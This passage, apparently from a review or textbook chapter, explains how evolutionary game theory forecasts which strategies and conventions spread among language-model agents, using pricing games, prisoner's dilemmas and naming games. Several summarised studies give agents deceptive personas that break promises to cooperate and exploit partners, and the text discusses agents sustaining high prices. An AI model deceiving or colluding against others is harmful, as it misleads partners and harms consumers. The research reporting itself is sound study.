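Retraining is the only one of these processes that changes the model's weights. If a provider rewarded a model for profitable prices, the more profitable choices would become more likely, much as they do under Cross learning. But the same weights determine the model's behaviour in many tasks, so training it for one market could change the prices it sets in another. If competing sellers use the same model, retraining would also change them all at once, whereas the equations assume that each seller learns separately. No experiment in this section involved retraining a model, so the results cannot show whether the equations would describe retraining well.

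Evolutionary equations most closely describe owners who switch models. These owners choose from a short list, and a researcher can measure how each model performs against the others instead of assuming how it learns. Huynh and colleagues did this by putting every pair of models together in groups of six and recording their average payoffs. They then simulated a population in which agents tend to copy the models of better-earning agents and new models rarely enter.

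The result depended on population size. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute least. At *p* = 0.9, it had the largest share of the long-run weight, 47%. The selected populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the equal-share model, had nearly all the weight at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, but selection still favoured Qwen3-235B at *p* = 0.1.

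Whether a newcomer appears to do better than the other agents can depend on population size. At *p* = 0.9, a single Qwen3-235B agent grouped with five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents earned 9.5 on average, and its partners earned 9.2, because the group often failed without its last contribution. If these six agents are the whole population, the newcomer is ahead. In a population of 30, most Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents are in groups without it and earn 20, so their average is about 18.1 (computed here) and Qwen3-235B looks like a bad choice.

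These forecasts depend on which models are included and on the prompt. Without Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna won in the larger population at moderate and high risk. The share of Qwen3-235B agents that contributed nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across prompts, so a change in wording could alter the payoffs that drive selection. The switching was also simulated, and real owners may choose a model for its cost or speed, or because they already use it for something else.

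A larger population does not always favour cooperation. In the shared-pool game at *g* = 1.8, a defector among cooperators earns 3.8, while the cooperators earn at most 3.6, regardless of their number. The equal-share model won because Qwen3-235B's missing contributions also reduced its own payoff. By the same reasoning, owners who compare profits across many markets might keep a high-pricing model if its rivals lose money by undercutting it. If undercutting is profitable, they would tend to switch to the model that undercuts.

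## Forecasting which strategies and conventions spread among language-model agents

Huynh and colleagues' forecast of which models would spread, where the winner depended on population size, is one use of a more general procedure. Game theorists call a game with measured payoffs an empirical game, and analysing one takes four steps:

- Choose the agent types. A type can be a model, a prompt or a written strategy.
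- Let every type play itself and every other type many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
- Put the table into a model of how types spread. The replicator equation suits a large population. For a small one, it is better to simulate agents that tend to copy those who earn more.
- Repeat the calculation with payoffs that differ by as much as the sampling error, with extra types and with other population sizes.

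### A worked example

Suppose two sellers meet for eight periods and charge either a high or a low price in each. If both prices are high, each seller earns 10 per period, and if both are low, each earns 4. If only one is low, that seller earns 12 and its rival earns nothing. An undercutter always charges the low price. A conditional high-pricer starts high and then copies its rival's last price. Against an undercutter, it earns nothing once and 4 seven times, an average of 3.5, while the undercutter averages 5. An unconditional high-pricer charges the high price whatever happens. (All figures in this example are invented or computed here.)

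| A seller's average payoff | Against conditional | Against undercutter | Against unconditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional high-pricer | 10 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Undercutter | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Unconditional high-pricer | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Leave out the unconditional type for now, and let *x* be the share of conditional high-pricers. The average payoffs are:

Conditional high-pricer: 10x + 3.5(1 − x) = 3.5 + 6.5x

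Undercutter: 5x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + x

Conditional high-pricers earn more when 5.5x > 0.5, where x is their share of the population, so the threshold is x = 1/11, or about 9%. The replicator equation predicts that high pricing takes over above that share and undercutting takes over below it. The game is in effect a stag hunt in which high prices have a very large basin of attraction.

The threshold is sensitive to sampling error because it depends on the small difference between 4 and 3.5. If the conditional high-pricer's true payoff against an undercutter were 3, the threshold would be 17%. If it were 4, there would be no threshold and high pricing would spread from any starting share.

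Population size also affects which strategy spreads. In a population of 12, a seller never meets itself, so conditional high-pricers earn more than undercutters only if there are at least three of them, or 25%. A small population can also cross this threshold by chance. At each step of the Moran process, a standard model from population genetics, one agent produces a copy of itself, which replaces an agent picked at random. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. In this model, a single conditional high-pricer among 11 undercutters takes over about 14% of the time, although the replicator equation predicts that it dies out. A single undercutter among 11 conditional high-pricers takes over only about 0.5% of the time.

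The market can also include unconditional high-pricers. Without undercutters, both kinds of high-pricer earn 10 and selection does not favour either, so their shares can drift. If *y* is the unconditional share, an undercutter that enters this market earns 5(1 − y) + 12y, or 5 + 7y. This exceeds 10 when *y* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The outcome depends on how far the drift has gone. If 90% of sellers are unconditional, undercutters spread to about half the population, mostly by replacing unconditional sellers. The undercutters then die out because too few unconditional sellers remain to exploit, leaving a market in which about 13% of sellers are unconditional and the rest are conditional. If *y* starts above 20/21, or about 95%, the undercutters take over permanently. A forecaster who had measured only conditional high-pricers and undercutters would have concluded that a few undercutters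 could never get back into a high-price market.

### Programs that read each other's code

Researchers have applied this procedure to LLM agents mainly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating corresponds to charging a high price. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. The agents all used Kimi-K2 but had different goals. One type aimed to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs. In each run, the agents wrote ten programs in turn, after seeing the opponent's previous one.

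In the prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation had two stable outcomes, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one, so the forecast depends on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of the first player's colour. In that game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. A forecast for one game can therefore fail in another, even with the same model and the same three goals.

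The types in this study are goals, and the strategies used to pursue them kept changing. After the first round, more than 90% of the programs were related to the opponent's previous program. The payoffs are averages over ten rounds of mutual adjustment, and longer matches might have produced different payoffs.

### Comparing models from different providers

Willis and co-authors developed a method that keeps strategies fixed. They asked a model to write complete strategies in words, had them translated into code and let the programs play each other. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied this method to four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another asked the model to criticise and improve its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a real situation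 such as a trade negotiation. The programs played 1,000-round matches, and Zúñiga Bolívar used the payoffs in a Moran process with 12 agents, run 500 times per condition.

In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the procedure with models from four Chinese companies. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over the whole population under the direct prompt. "Equal start" means four agents of each type, and "aggressive majority" means eight aggressive agents and two of each other type. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

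| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
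| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

If chance alone decided which strategies took over, aggressive ones would do so in 33% of runs that began with an equal mix and 67% of runs that began with an aggressive majority. When there were no errors, they took over far less often than this with every model. If the agents were sellers, they would usually end up charging high prices.

Errors changed the forecast more than the choice of model did. Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen3-Max with Kimi K2.5 as resistant to takeover, which fits the results without errors, but with errors, aggressive Qwen3-Max strategies took over more often than those of any other model in the table. A forecaster therefore needs to know how often real agents misread a price or act by mistake.

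Prompt wording can also create a minimum share that cooperative strategies need before they can spread. For Gemini 2.5 Flash under the direct prompt, cooperative strategies earned slightly more against aggressive ones (1.239 per round) than aggressive strategies earned against each other (1.232). If the neutral type is left out, cooperation could therefore spread from any share. Under the disguised prompt, the corresponding figures were 0.985 and 1.290, and cooperation needed a share above about 28% to spread (computed here). Aggressive majorities took over in 65% of runs under the disguised prompt and 24% under the direct prompt.

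Zúñiga Bolívar also found that, from an equal start without errors, cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the May study and in 6 of 12 for the Chinese models. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies cooperate almost fully with each other. They earn nearly the same, like the two kinds of high-pricer in the worked example, so luck largely decides which of them wins.

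The results also depend on which model translates the strategies into code. In the May study, each provider's own model translated its strategies, which mixes differences in strategy with differences in coding ability. GPT-5.4 Mini translated all the strategies from the Chinese models. When Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate about a tenth of the strategies, the most frequent winner changed in 5 of the 12 combinations, and the cooperative count rose from 6 to 9. The share of runs won by aggressive strategies changed by at most four percentage points under the direct prompt, so it is the more reliable forecast.

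Running the Moran process 500 times reduces the error from the simulation, but every run uses the same small library of strategies. To estimate the full sampling error, a researcher would have to have each model generate new libraries and repeat the procedure.

### What messages change

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, estimated how much sampling error affects the forecast. They gave agents based on Gemma-3-12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Each pairing played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas, 15 with messages and 15 without, and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. They then redrew the games at random 2,000 times, built a new payoff table from each draw and recalculated the stable outcomes.

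Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the draws and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70%, and the deceptive type died out. Honest agents used messages to explain accidental defections and return to cooperation. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, so their partners stopped trusting them.

The 70% shows how uncertain a forecast from so few games can be. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' payoff table, benevolent agents earned 2.34 per round against neutral ones, and neutral agents earned 2.33 against each other. A lead that small can easily disappear in another sample of 15 games.

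In a four-player game, messages helped deceivers, the opposite of their effect in the two-player game. Each agent either harvested apples for itself or did unpaid cleaning that kept the apples growing for everyone. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while its partners' payoff fell from 2.14 to 1.38. It often promised to clean and then harvested. A victim in the two-player game could respond to a broken promise by defecting, but a victim who stopped cleaning in the four-player game would have hurt the whole group.

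### Computed forecasts and actual populations

None of these four studies compared its forecast with what later happened in a population whose members actually switched type. They took payoffs from real games between LLM agents or their programs, but only computed how the types would spread.

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes could be used to check such forecasts. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that twelve agents based on the same model repeatedly decided how much to give each other. After each game, the half that earned more survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. A forecaster could measure payoffs between the first generation's strategies, compute a forecast from them and compare it with the tenth generation.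 The forecast might well fail, because the measured payoffs would not cover the strategies that new agents write later.

The number of agents or the way they copy each other might also change the result. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that a later study by Willis and co-authors, which simulated cultural evolution among hundreds of agents, found that newer models made outcomes worse. The Moran simulations with 12 agents suggest the opposite.

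### How conventions arise

Evolutionary models can also forecast conventions, where agents mainly need to act alike. The economist H. Peyton Young published the standard model in 1993. Players repeatedly play a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. Each player looks at a random sample of others' recent choices and usually picks the best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

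At first the record of past choices is mixed, so different players draw samples that favour different sides. Eventually, several players in a row happen to draw samples that favour the same side. Their choices enter the record and make later samples more likely to favour that side too. Once the record contains only that side, every sample does as well, and only mistakes can end the convention.

As in the stag hunt with 30 hunters, rare mistakes make players more likely to end up with the convention that takes more mistakes to overturn. If two conventions have equal payoffs, neither is more likely in the model, and which one the players adopt depends on early accidents.

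Anagnou and Salge describe Young's evidence from over 300 Indian villages. Almost all landowners and labourers within a village shared the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

A high price is not a convention of this kind in a one-shot market, because each seller gains by undercutting the others. If sellers punish price cuts, as in the worked example, matching the others' price can become the best response. Anagnou and Salge point out that Calvano's Q-learners, which punished price cuts, settled on different prices across runs with identical settings.

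### Naming games

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests whether LLM agents form conventions in a naming game. Each interaction pairs two random agents from a population of 24, and each agent chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions but does not mention the larger population.

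Agents running on each of the four models tested settled on a shared letter, with three of the models getting there by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some agreement is unsurprising because agents earn points for matching, an objection Anagnou and Salge also raise. Forecasting which letter the agents will settle on is harder.

All the letters have the same payoff, so Young's model would give each an equal chance of becoming the convention. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but populations settled on M more often than on Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only once agents interact.

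They traced the bias in one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to how agents respond to failed matches. After a success, agents almost always repeated the letter, and after one failure they almost always switched. An agent that failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall. They then met M more often in successful matches, which reinforced it.

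In a naming game, the choices agents make before they have any history can be very weak predictors of the convention the population settles on, whereas in the pricing experiments the model with the highest opening prices also settled on the highest prices. A forecaster therefore also has to measure how the model responds to different histories.

### A forecast from measured responses

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did exactly that. They used games with two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history. They then tracked *x*ₖ, the share of agents whose memory contains history *k*:

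dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The sum covers all the ways of arriving at *k*, and the term −xₖ accounts for agents that leave it. Unlike the replicator equation, this one contains no payoffs, so they affect the forecast only through the measured choices.

Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed a few, and created others where agents had none. Agents based on four models had nearly identical initial preferences between the words "her" and "his", but populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

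In small populations, chance strongly affected which word won. As the population grew, one word won more and more often until the outcome became certain. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents, for one model choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for another choosing between "Black" and "White". Above that size, simulations matched the equation's forecast. Agreement on the other word was sometimes stable too, but populations this large never reached it when they started without a history.

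This is the closest any of these studies comes to checking a forecast, but the check is only partial. The large simulations used stored choice probabilities instead of calling the LLMs. Flint and colleagues report that simulations of this kind agree closely with direct runs of the LLMs.

The method is hard to extend to prices. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,024 full histories. With Calvano's fifteen prices, it could have about 577 billion (computed here). A forecaster would have to group similar histories and test whether the model responds to them in the same way.

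### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with a population that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population with Llama-3-70B (1 agent in 48) to 67% with Llama-2-70b-Chat (16 in 24; both counts computed here). Human experiments have found a threshold of about 25%. The favoured letter took more agents to overturn, and Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the other letter even without any added agents.

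A firm could therefore shift a convention in some populations, but not in others, by running a few agents that never change their choice. Pushing a market towards high prices would be more expensive than pushing a population towards a particular letter. In the worked example, a seller that always charges the high price earns nothing when a rival undercuts it, so someone would have to cover its losses until the other sellers raised their prices too.

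Agents that can see everyone's opinion may respond differently to group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the majority affects an agent's choice between two opinions in groups of 20 to 500. An S-shaped curve with two parameters fitted the responses. In its usual form, the probability of choosing opinion A is

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

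where *m* runs from −1 (everyone else holds the other opinion) to 1 (everyone else holds A), β is the pull of the majority and *h* is the agent's own bias. If β is below 1, the group always ends up in the same state. At β = 1.5, either opinion can keep a stable majority as long as *h* is between about −0.21 and 0.21 (computed here).

In larger groups, the measured pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the bias shrank. A large group can therefore remain stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose on their own. Large populations in the naming game always settled on the favoured word, but agents in that game see only their own recent interactions, however large the population is, and they start without an established majority.

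### Networks and memory

Random pairing describes most markets poorly, because a seller competes mainly with its neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran a coordination game with ten letters on eight networks of 16 agents, where each agent had three neighbours. Four of the networks were well connected, and the other four had tight clusters or longer paths between agents.

| Interactions remembered | Rounds to settle, well connected | Rounds to settle, clustered | Final matches, well connected | Final matches, clustered |
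| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

In well-connected networks, agents with longer memories held on to outdated choices. In clustered networks, longer memories helped neighbours agree, but different clusters often agreed on different letters. A population there counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped falling, so it could settle while still divided, with pairs matching about nine times out of ten.

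Agents that linked different parts of a network matched their neighbours less often than other agents in the same network did, because their neighbours used different letters from one another. Longer memory made this worse. If pricing agents behave similarly, a chain with shops in several towns would have the most trouble following local price conventions, and average prices across the towns could hide the differences between those conventions.

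Fictitious play fitted these agents better than reinforcement did, by the widest margin when memory was shortest. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as the original Gemini agent 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 94%. The rule may therefore apply to more than one model, but small differences in response can still matter. In the two-letter game, a slight asymmetry after failed matches was enough to decide which letter a whole population adopted.
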